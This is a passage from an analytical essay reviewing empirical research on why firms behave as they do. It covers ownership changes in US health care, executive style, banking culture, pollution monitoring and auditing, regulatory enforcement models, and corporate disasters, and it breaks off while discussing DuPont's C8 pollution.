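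Medicare paid a fixed amount for each unit of Epogen, a drug for anaemia. Eliason and colleagues estimate that doses rose by 129% after a purchase, mostly within about six months. The simple average rose by only 32%, from 4,729 to 6,223 units per session. Part of the gap probably comes from patients who went from no Epogen to some, because the estimate uses logarithms, which give a rise from zero enormous weight.

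After they were bought, the clinics also used more of the iron drug Venofer and less of Ferrlecit, which works equally well. Medicare paid for whole vials, even if a clinic threw most of each vial away. A clinic that needed 100 milligrams could take 25 from each of four vials and bill for 400 milligrams if it used Venofer, which came in 100-milligram vials, but for only 250 if it used Ferrlecit, which came in smaller ones.

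The chains also replaced nurses with cheaper technicians at the clinics they bought, and gave each employee about 12% more patients. New patients became 8.5% less likely to get a kidney transplant or join the waiting list within a year, and their chance of surviving that year fell by 1.7%. One measure did improve, as dialysis more often removed enough waste from the blood. The chains had manuals that set out how to treat patients, and once a chain took over a clinic, doses of Epogen became nearly twice as predictable from a patient's characteristics. Someone who had read a chain's manual could therefore have predicted much of what a clinic would do after the chain bought it.

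However, chains had more to gain from high doses than independent clinics did. Medicare paid roughly $10 for 1,000 units of Epogen. An independent clinic that later joined a chain paid about $8.82 for them, leaving a profit of $1.18. The chains negotiated volume discounts and paid about $7.85, leaving $2.15, so the independent clinic would have earned 55% as much on the same doses. Eliason and colleagues attribute half of the rise in profits after a chain bought a clinic to Epogen, and think the discounts are the main reason independent clinics hadn't already copied the chains. But these clinics still made money on every extra unit, and a discount on drugs doesn't explain why they employed more nurses.

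*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes bought between 2000 and 2017 by private equity funds, which typically buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Discounts are a less likely explanation for its findings. The results were similar when the funds bought large chains that stayed the same size, so they don't simply reflect small businesses joining big ones.

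In a simple comparison, the purchases raised deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days by about 2%. But the homes also began to take healthier patients, which hides some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance between patients' own homes and the nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a nursing home nearby, and living close to one that a fund owns should have little to do with how ill someone is. This method gave an increase of 11%, or one or two more deaths per 100 patients if 15 would otherwise have died in that period.

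Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a fund bought a home, although the homes employed more registered nurses. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality declined mainly in homes with larger debts and other liabilities. Funds choose which homes to buy and tend to pick larger ones in cities, so the effect on other homes could differ.

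The old and new owners both ran these homes for profit under the same Medicare rules. The funds that bought them had more debt to pay off and less time to make their money. These are incentives too, but an analyst who thinks only of "a for-profit nursing home" will miss them. They may be easy to discover, since finding out who owns a home and how much it owes takes much less work than interviewing its staff.

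### Executives who move between firms

Studying managers is harder, because a new manager often arrives just when a company's circumstances are changing. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate the two effects by tracking about 500 executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. They estimated what each company would normally do, given its past practice, the year and its finances, then checked whether its decisions differed from this pattern in the same way at both companies where an executive had worked. For example, if a company makes more acquisitions than usual under someone whose previous employer also did, they attribute some of the extra acquisitions to the executive.

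When Bertrand and Schoar took account of individual executives, the share of variation in company behaviour they could explain rose by a little over four percentage points on average. The share rose from 91% to about 96% for capital spending, and by 11 points for the number of acquisitions. An executive a quarter of the way up the ranking for acquisitions made about 0.5 fewer a year than expected, while one three-quarters of the way up made about 0.4 more. The average company made only 0.7 a year, so these differences are large.

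One objection is that boards choose executives for their style. A board that wants to expand will look for someone who likes buying companies. If it would have hired someone like that anyway, the acquisitions are the board's policy, and an analyst who knew the company's opportunities might have predicted them. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that companies don't choose executives at random. They found that a company's decisions hardly moved towards the new executive's style in the three years before the executive arrived, so the changes weren't already under way. But a board may decide on a new strategy and wait for the new executive to start it.

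Deaths and illnesses provide a better test, since the board doesn't choose when they happen. If chief executives had strong personal styles, replacing one who had died should sharply change some companies' policies, in one direction or another. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that policies varied no more than usual after such departures. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies and found no unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability. Policies did change more than usual after other departures, especially when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues think executives may influence policy in these cases, but in ways the board expects. They also found that executives didn't seem to take their styles to new employers.

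This test can't show that anyone in the job would have made the same decisions, because after a death, a board that likes its current strategy will probably promote a deputy who agrees with it.

The original result also has a statistical problem. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned executives to companies where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers explained companies' decisions about as well as the real ones did. This can happen because policies tend to last for several years. Suppose a company acquires no other companies for five years, then three a year for the next five. Any executive assigned to the second period will seem to favour acquisitions.

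Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, partly defends the method. If few executives change companies, shuffling them can leave the results almost unchanged even when their influence is real. Carow recommends creating artificial data in which executives do have an influence, shuffling the executives in that data too, and checking how much the results change. This shows whether the test could have detected the influence.

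Boards' choices seem to be better evidence about a company's future than executives' personal histories. When a company appoints an executive known for cutting costs, an analyst should probably ask what the board wanted before asking how much that person cut elsewhere.

### Measuring culture

Culture doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so researchers have to measure it indirectly. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal, describes an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. The researchers asked some of the employees about their jobs and the others about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private, so nobody could check the results they reported. They knew which side would win $20 on each toss.

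Honest people should win about 50% of the time. The employees who had answered questions about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which could easily be luck. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%, which suggests they reported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins (8.2 of 50). Both groups could win the same money with the same risk of being caught, so the difference must have come from what they had been thinking about. Similar questions about work didn't have this effect on people in other industries. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the bank's business culture encouraged dishonesty, although misreporting a coin toss is very different from defrauding a customer.

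In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported similar experiments with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding these bankers of their jobs didn't make them significantly more dishonest. Perhaps banks in different places have different cultures. Cohn and colleagues replied that selective participation might explain the result, since a bank that expects to look bad has a good reason to refuse to take part. Their own earlier finding may also have been partly due to chance, as it came from one fairly small group. A general belief about bankers is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a particular bank will do.

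In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham studied real misconduct using the employment and disciplinary records of American financial advisers. They counted customer complaints that had led to a substantial settlement or an award against the adviser. To measure the influence of colleagues, they looked at mergers, which give advisers new colleagues they haven't chosen.

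The method compares branches of the same firm. Suppose a firm with offices in Denver and Tulsa merges with a rival that has offices in both cities. The rival's Denver advisers have clean records, but some of its Tulsa advisers don't. The firm's original advisers in both cities work under the same general policies. If misconduct then rises among the original advisers in Tulsa but not in Denver, their new colleagues are a likely cause.

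Dimmock, Gerken and Graham found that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a merger brought them a colleague with a history of it. If an adviser's chance of misconduct in a year would have been 1%, it rises to 1.37%. This hardly changes a prediction about one adviser, but a firm with 10,000 such advisers should expect 37 more cases a year.

The advisers may not have picked up new norms. They may instead have noticed that a colleague who got caught still had a job, and concluded that the penalty was smaller than they had thought. In that case they were responding to incentives, and their colleagues had only changed their beliefs about the penalty. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A firm could correct a false belief about penalties by publicising dismissals, but this might do little to change what advisers regard as normal.

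### When competition narrows the differences

If competition drives out costly habits, firms with strong competitors should differ less from one another. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen studied competition between English public hospitals in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). They scored each hospital's management by interviewing its staff about practices such as setting targets and dealing with poor performance. Governments rarely close hospitals where they expect a tight election, so these places have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management quality. Bloom and colleagues used this difference to estimate that one more rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average hospital past roughly 15% of the others. Patients were also more likely to survive a heart attack.

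This shows that competition improved the average hospital, but not that it made hospitals more alike, because the differences between them would have remained if they had all improved by the same amount. Chad Syverson's 2004 study of American ready-mixed concrete plants provides more direct evidence. Concrete has to reach the customer before it sets, so plants compete only with others nearby. Where many plants were close together, their productivity was higher on average and varied less, as one would expect if customers can leave the worst plants.

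In any given month, 98.4% of dialysis patients stayed at the same clinic, and they didn't become more likely to switch after a chain bought it. A third of the local markets had only one clinic. Eliason and colleagues found that treatment changed in much the same way after a purchase whether or not the purchase had reduced local competition. To judge whether competition will make firms behave alike, an analyst has to know whether customers can recognise bad service and go elsewhere.

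Competition can also change how an owner behaves. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta, who found that private equity funds increased nurse staffing at nursing homes in competitive markets and reduced it where there was little competition. One possible reason is that the funds responded more strongly than other owners to whatever was most profitable locally. If so, predicting what would happen to a home's staffing required knowing both whether a fund had bought it and how much competition it faced.

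### How much the inside accounts for

Several researchers have used methods like Bertrand and Schoar's to divide the variation in firms' results among its sources. Carow lists some of their estimates:

| What varies | Share due to individual managers | Share due to other lasting differences between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of investment funds | 8% | 4% |
| Quality of reported accounts | 19% | 22% |
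| Price of loans to companies | 22% | 7% |
| Innovation | 28% | 48% |

Observable characteristics, the year and chance account for the rest. The shares attributed to managers may be too high, for the reason Jarosiewicz and Ross give. The last column combines internal factors, such as the firm's culture, with lasting features of its surroundings, such as its location, so the sum of the two columns is not the share due to internal factors.

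Even a perfect estimate of the share of variation in behaviour due to internal differences would apply only to the firms in the sample, because that share depends on how much the firms' incentives differ. Suppose chemical companies vary in the proportion of required valves they fit, and internal differences produce a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In one country, fines and inspections vary widely between regions, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the two sources are unrelated, their variances add, so internal differences account for 100 out of 1,000, or 10% of the total variance. In another country, the rules are nearly uniform and add variation with a standard deviation of only 5 points. Internal differences then account for 100 out of 125, or 80%, although the companies are internally no more varied than in the first country.

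Shares also depend on the decision. *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance* reports that observable characteristics explain companies' debt and cash holdings much better than their takeover defences. Dessein and Santos's theoretical model in *Managerial Style and Attention* gives one reason why industries might differ as well. In the model, managers have limited attention, and in complex surroundings they concentrate on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions. In simpler surroundings, they use their attention to make up for their weaknesses, and firms behave more alike.

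Most of the large ownership effects in these studies come from American health care, where the government pays much of the bill and patients find it hard to judge quality or switch providers. A chemical company's customers may be able to switch suppliers easily, but they don't see the condition of its tanks, so their ability to switch may do little to improve safety. Studies of pulp mills and trucking firms under safety and environmental rules are more relevant to a chemical company than the health care studies are.

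## Why firms obey or break safety and environmental rules

If the compliance rule is right, closer monitoring should make firms behave better, because it raises the expected penalty. Studies of air pollution in the United States and factory waste in India found that it did. But many firms seem to obey even where inspections are rare and fines are small, which fits the rule less well.

### Days when nobody was measuring

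The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine dust and soot in the air. Measuring it every day costs about twice as much as measuring it every sixth day, so many monitoring stations took readings only every sixth day. The agency published the dates a year ahead.

The EPA uses the readings to judge whole counties. If a county fails, its factories face stricter rules and more inspections, and its government can lose federal money for roads. A station that takes readings every sixth day covers only about 61 days a year, so cutting pollution on those days improves the county's record as much as cutting it all year.

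*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 stations that took readings every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. This gap disappeared when a station closed, and there was no such gap near stations that measured every day. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average reading in the previous month had been above the annual limit, but there was none when recent readings had been far below the limit.

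Pollution therefore followed the incentives closely, but factories probably didn't arrange this alone. They don't usually see last month's readings, and a factory that cut production would bear the whole cost while every other factory in the county shared the benefit. Local governments have the readings and a reason to act on them. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. But the schedule seems to account for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't explain most of the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days.

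Large gaps in air pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These factories run at about 60% of capacity, so they can easily move production from one day to another, whereas a coal power station that runs around the clock can't. An analyst who knew only the penalties could have predicted cleaner air on monitored days, but not which firms would cut their pollution.

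Local governments run many air-quality monitors themselves, so they could also switch them off when they expect high pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to stop working when the same governments were forecasting bad air. They found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

Having outsiders run monitoring stations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, examines a Chinese reform that assigned outside firms to run cities' stations. Some cities then gave other contracts to the firm that ran their stations, and pollution dropped around the time they signed. The reform led to more of these contracts where city leaders were young enough to hope for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older.

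### Who pays the auditor

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to make outside monitors more honest. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the regulator. Officially, the regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to work as an auditor.

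However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid an average of about $480, and some auditors charged as little as $200. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. When independent engineers took their own readings, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly used them. (Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, partly because the regulator wasn't following them up.)

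The researchers changed the system for two years at about half of the 473 plants in the study, which they chose at random:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
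4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits under the old system, and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported higher pollution under the new system. They had the same owners and presumably the same culture in both cases, so the change in incentives is the likely explanation.

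Better pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about $520 more than making them up, while average pay rose by only about $420. An auditor who cared only about immediate income would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. The engineers' checks made this risky, because an auditor caught inventing numbers might get no more work. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But auditors' reported readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this pay had an effect of its own.

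Plants under the new system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and roughly halves if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This seems to be because plants responded to the penalties the regulator actually used, which were quite different from those in the law. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

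To predict what happened, an outsider would have needed to know who paid the auditors and which violations the regulator punished, because the law alone suggested that audits would be honest and plants cleaner. The outsider could have learned both facts without knowing anything about the plants' internal workings. The same conflict of interest is very common elsewhere. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor.

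### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington drew attention to a pattern that the compliance rule has trouble explaining. As *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper on the same problem, describes it, firms comply a significant part of the time even though the EPA rarely pursues the violations it finds and the expected penalty for a firm it does pursue is small compared with the cost of complying.

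Harrington's solution keeps the assumption that firms care only about money, but has regulators take account of each firm's record. They divide firms into a lenient group, which they rarely inspect, and a strict group, which they inspect often and fine heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group and has to pass an inspection to get back.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this idea with the following numbers, in experimental dollars:

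| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
| Expected fine for a violation | $10 | $150 |
| Effect of an inspection on the firm's group | A violator moves to the strict group | A firm that obeys has a 90% chance of moving to the lenient group |

Suppose obeying costs $200 a period. This is more than the expected fine in either group, so the compliance rule predicts that the firm will never obey. But a firm that keeps violating in the strict group stays there indefinitely and pays an average of $150 a period in fines. If it obeys instead, it has a 45% chance each period (50% × 90%) of returning to the lenient group, where it can break the rules at an average cost of $10 a period until an inspector catches it.

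A firm that obeys only in the strict group spends an average of about 2.2 periods there, then five in the lenient group. Each cycle costs it about $494 over 7.2 periods, or $68 a period. This is less than half what it would pay by always violating in the strict group, so it obeys there even though the expected fine is below the cost of obeying.

The regulator also gets more compliance from the same number of inspections. Inspectors visit this firm in about 29% of periods. If they visited at random at that rate and fined the firm $300 for every violation they found, the expected fine would be about $88 and the firm would never obey.

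However, this firm obeys only 31% of the time. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants firms to obey all the time. A firm that always obeys has nothing to fear from the strict group, because it will never be sent there. Harrington's model can therefore explain why firms obey more than the expected fine would suggest, but it can't explain an industry where nearly every firm obeys nearly all the time. It also makes the rather odd prediction that firms with good records break the rules while firms with bad records obey them.

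The 114 students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment behaved roughly as the model predicts. With the numbers above, they obeyed 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one, whereas people who calculated perfectly would have obeyed 100% and 0% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan also cite evidence from real firms. Eric Helland found that American regulators inspected pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after catching them in a violation. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

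*Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation based on incentives, in which the regulator tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. Suppose a company has two plants. Obeying would cost $2m at one and $300,000 at the other, and the expected penalty is $200,000 at each. If the regulator treats the plants separately, neither obeys, and the company expects to pay $400,000 in penalties. If the regulator instead offers to overlook the violation at the first plant as long as the second obeys, the company accepts, because this costs it only $300,000. An outsider would see the regulator ignoring a violation at one plant, and the other plant obeying even though this cost $100,000 more than its expected penalty.

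### How much firms really comply

Firms' compliance may be less of a puzzle than it looks, because it is often far from complete. Heyes (1998) reports that British firms with numerical limits on what they discharged into water complied 74% of the time on average, and 48% in the worst region. He adds that published compliance rates in most countries are below 100%, often well below.

Published compliance rates can also be too high. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, but independent engineers found that only 56% were. Arlen (2022), in *Battle for Our Souls*, cites a study by Eugene Soltes that found frequent violations inside three average public companies, which suggests that public enforcement records miss many violations.

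Average penalties can also be misleading. If a regulator ignores small violations and closes plants for large ones, as happened to some extent in Gujarat, the average penalty will be low because most violations are small, but a firm considering a large violation would still risk closure.

### Norms, reputation and fear

Even so, some firms obey rules that would be cheaper to break. Besides targeting, three common explanations are that their managers think they ought to obey, that they want to protect the firm's reputation, and that they overestimate the penalties.

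The best evidence that norms affect compliance comes from cases where threats backfire. *Certainty of Punishment* cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance with environmental rules. It also notes that small financial incentives can weaken people's wish to do the right thing. A manager who had been obeying out of respect for the law may treat a small fine as the price of breaking it. The compliance rule can't explain this, because a greater threat of punishment should never make a firm less willing to obey. But the threats may not have caused the fall in compliance, since regulators may threaten firms whose conduct is already getting worse.

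Reputation is another incentive, though it doesn't appear in the law. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton use the term "social licence" for what neighbours, activists and others expect of a company. They say these expectations can be stricter than regulation, and can lead companies to do more than the law requires even when this is unlikely to be profitable. They also say there are limits to how unprofitable such measures can be. If a company gains nothing from such spending, not even a quicker permit, its managers may have approved it because they agreed with the neighbours.

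Managers may overestimate penalties because they hear about large fines but not about violations that nobody noticed. In the shut-off valve example, the chance of detection was 10%, and fitting the valves made financial sense only above 40%. A manager who has just read about a fine at a nearby plant might easily think the chance is 50%. This mistake can last a long time because a company that always obeys the rules never learns how often its violations would have gone unnoticed.

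Some evidence suggests that firms revise their beliefs this way. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American paper mills and found that after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate even at plants under the old system if engineers had recently checked their work, although this result is tentative.

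These explanations lead to different predictions about what firms would do if the regulator announced that it would carry out no inspections for two years:

| Why the firm obeys | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| It wants to leave the strict group | Stop obeying immediately |
| Its managers think they should obey | Continue, at least until cheating by competitors became hard to bear |
| It wants to protect its reputation | Continue where customers or neighbours could see the results |
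| Its managers overestimate the penalties | Stop once they believed the announcement |

A regulator would rarely try this on purpose, but budget cuts sometimes have a similar effect. Until either happens, all four firms would have the same clean record.

### Pulp mills and trucks

Robert Kagan, Neil Gunningham and Dorothy Thornton have made perhaps the best direct comparison of incentives and internal causes, by asking similar questions about two very different industries. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), they studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They compared how much pollution the mills released into rivers, including chlorine compounds and oxygen-consuming waste, and interviewed managers about how they made environmental decisions.

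Pulp mills had become much cleaner over the previous decades, and *Shades of Green*, the book about the study, describes steadily tightening regulation as crucial to this. But many mills had gone well beyond what the law required, and some had improved much more than others. Pressure from local communities and activists, economic constraints and managers' attitudes together explained this better than differences between countries' regulations, which didn't explain it very well.

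The researchers sorted managers' styles into five types: laggards, reluctant compliers, committed compliers, strategists and true believers. A reluctant complier does the minimum, a strategist looks for ways to profit from being clean, and a true believer thinks it is right. Mills whose managers were closer to true believers generally did better. So an analyst who knew the regulations could have predicted that all the mills would improve, but would also have needed to know about the managers and the neighbours to predict which would improve most.

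Fourteen mills are too few to separate these causes reliably. Managers of a clean mill also find it easy to sound committed in an interview, so their attitudes may partly reflect the mill's record. Larger samples offer some support for the idea that the company matters. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) cite a study by Wayne Gray and Mary Deily that found that plants belonging to the same firm tended to have similar compliance records, while the firm's size and profitability made no significant difference. A shared culture could explain this, but so could a shared legal department or regulators who treat all of a company's plants alike. Another study they cite found that changes of ownership had little effect on compliance, unlike the large effects on care when clinics and nursing homes changed hands.

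The same three researchers then studied diesel emissions from trucks and found that economic factors mattered much more. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) describes trucking as a highly competitive market with many small firms. Firms could cut their emissions most effectively by buying trucks with newer, cleaner engines. The government required manufacturers to make new engines cleaner, but generally let owners keep driving their old trucks.

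Their earlier article, *Compliance costs, regulation, and environmental performance* (2008), concludes that the cost of new engines limited what regulators were willing to demand of truck owners and was far too large for government subsidies to make much difference. A firm's emissions depended more on what it could afford, which the researchers call its "economic licence", than on its social licence. FleetOwner's *Are emissions-reducing strategies working?* (2008) reports that trucking associations lobbied against California's plan to phase out old engines.

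A trucking firm may have cleaner engines simply because newer trucks save it money. Suppose a new truck costs $100,000 more than an old one but saves 20 cents a mile in fuel and repairs. A long-distance firm that drives each truck 120,000 miles a year saves $24,000 a year and recovers the extra cost in just over four years. A local firm that drives each truck 25,000 miles a year saves only $5,000 and needs 20 years. The long-distance firm will therefore buy newer trucks, which have cleaner engines, even if the local firm's owner cares more about the environment.

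The local owner may not be able to act on that concern. If the firm has ten trucks, revenue of $1.5m and a 3% profit margin, it makes $45,000 a year, which is less than half the extra cost of one new truck. It can't charge more, because customers can easily find a cheaper haulier. Satz and Ferejohn's account of scarcity would predict this.

Pulp mills differ from trucking firms in other ways too. A mill stays in one place for decades, and people downstream know whose waste is in the river, whereas nobody can tell which truck caused the haze over a motorway. Regulators can also visit a few dozen mills and negotiate with each one, but they can't do that with hundreds of thousands of truck owners. All these differences would make mills more likely to comply, so comparing only these two industries can't show how much each difference matters. Studying small firms with thin margins whose pollution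 is easy to trace, such as dry cleaners, would help.

Owners in the trucking study who kept old engines usually weren't breaking any rule, so the study also doesn't show that small firms obey the law only when it's profitable. If the law had required every owner to replace old engines, each firm's competitors would have faced the same cost, and prices could have risen to cover it. A manager who won't spend $100,000 alone may be willing to spend it when competitors have to as well.

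### Three kinds of offender

When a regulator finds a violation, it has to decide what to do about it, and this depends on why the firm broke the rule. Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of offender in a 1984 essay on the "criminology of the corporation":

| Offender | Why it breaks the rule | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Breaking the rule pays | Inspect often and impose heavy penalties |
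| Principled | Its managers usually obey, but think this rule is unreasonable | Explain the rule, listen to objections and make exceptions where they are right |
| Incompetent | Nobody knew about the rule or made sure the firm followed it | Give advice and help the firm set up a better system |

Suppose an inspector finds three chemical plants without the required valves. At the first, the finance department worked out that paying the fine was cheaper than installing them. At the second, the chief engineer believes the valves would make the plant's unusual tanks more likely to leak. At the third, the managers haven't seen the notice about the valves because it is still in the post room.

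A heavier fine might change the first company's mind. It would probably make the second less cooperative, and its engineer might stop telling inspectors about other problems. The third would respond just as well to a phone call, but if the regulator relies on phone calls, the first company will ignore them.

Inspectors usually can't tell at the start which kind of offender they are dealing with, since a calculating manager can claim to have lost the notice. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties if it fails. But a company then faces almost no penalty for its first violation. If fitting the valves costs $2m and the company can earn 10% a year on its money, waiting a year for the first warning saves it $200,000. A regulator can reduce this temptation by inspecting firms more often after a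 warning, much as in Harrington's model.

A company can also be more than one kind of offender. If only large purchases go to its finance department, it may automatically obey rules that cost little to follow but weigh whether obeying expensive ones is worth the money.

Penalties can fail even against a calculating firm. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which managers' pay undermines enforcement. Suppose a manager faces an expected personal loss of $100,000 under the law for a violation that earns the company $10m. The shareholders can offer a $150,000 bonus for higher profits, without anyone mentioning the violation, and the manager will still gain by breaking the law.

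Admati and colleagues also criticise the common policy of reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or have a compliance programme. Suppose the $10m violation carries a penalty of $60m and a 20% chance of detection. The expected penalty is $12m, so the violation is unprofitable. Now suppose a compliance programme costs $1m a year and entitles the company to a 40% discount. The expected penalty falls to $7.2m, and the violation becomes profitable even after paying for the programme. If the programme raised the chance of detection to 28%, the discounted expected penalty and the programme would together cost about $11.1m, and the violation would be unprofitable again. The discount therefore works only if the programme is effective, so the regulator needs to know what the programme does inside the company.

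The most useful evidence on incompetent firms comes from workplace inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

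If costs fell by 26% and injuries by only 9%, the average cost per injury fell by about 19%. The inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular, or changed which injuries workers and managers reported.

The fall in compensation costs suggests that some employers had been overlooking safety precautions that would have saved more money than they cost, just as the Mumbai mill owners overlooked the financial benefit of recording defects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a moderate increase in safety spending might not show up in a firm's sales or credit rating.

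The inspections could have reduced injuries in several ways. An inspector may have pointed out an unguarded machine that nobody had thought about. Managers may have realised that inspections really happen, or feared a larger fine next time. A safety officer may have used the inspector's report to get money that the finance department had refused, as some plant managers did with the energy audits. Free advice without the threat of a fine would prevent many of the same injuries at lower cost if the firms mainly lacked information, but it would achieve very little if they were mainly afraid of the next visit.

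## What investigations of corporate disasters show

Compliance studies can show that a firm broke a rule, but they rarely show who decided to break it or what that person knew. After a serious accident or fraud, courts and official inquiries can force a company to hand over its memos, emails and test results, and can question its managers under oath. Researchers can then read about decisions they would otherwise have to infer from the outcomes. But they can still disagree about what kind of explanation the records support.

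### Three explanations of one decision

The best-known demonstration of this is a study of a government, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969). It gives three explanations for why the United States imposed a naval blockade on Cuba after discovering Soviet missiles there in October 1962.

Model I treats the government as one rational person choosing the best option. On this view, it chose a blockade because that was firmer than a diplomatic protest and less dangerous than an air strike. Model II treats the government as a set of organisations that follow routines. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a small, precise air strike, but the air force had planned a much larger one and couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Model III treats the decision as the result of bargaining between individuals. The military chiefs wanted to attack, while the president's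 brother and the defence secretary argued for a blockade.

Allison compares foreign policy to a game of chess seen on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would at first assume that each side had one player with a plan. After several games, the viewer might suspect that each side was a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players bargaining over every move.

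Applied to a company, Model I is an incentive explanation and Models II and III are mechanism explanations, although the people bargaining in Model III also have incentives. Allison describes his three models as ways of generating hypotheses, which would still need testing. An event that fits all three models can't show which is right.

Bendor and Hammond (1992) argue in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that the comparison is also unfair to Model I. Allison's rational government seems to know everything relevant, whereas real governments are very unsure what their rivals can do and want. A rational government that allowed for this uncertainty might act quite differently. An analyst who thinks incentives can't explain a disaster should therefore check whether they can once the model includes the decision-makers' uncertainty. Models II and III are also hard to tell apart, since both can involve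 several imperfectly rational people with conflicting aims.

### DuPont and C8

The American chemical company DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. Between 1951 and 2013, its plant in West Virginia released C8 into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and contaminated the drinking water of about 70,000 people. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to work out whether the pollution was profitable, given what the managers knew.

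They focus on a meeting in May 1984. By then DuPont's scientists knew that C8 was toxic, didn't break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported birth defects in rats, DuPont had monitored the babies of seven workers exposed to C8. Two of the babies had eye or nostril defects. Then employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found C8 in it.

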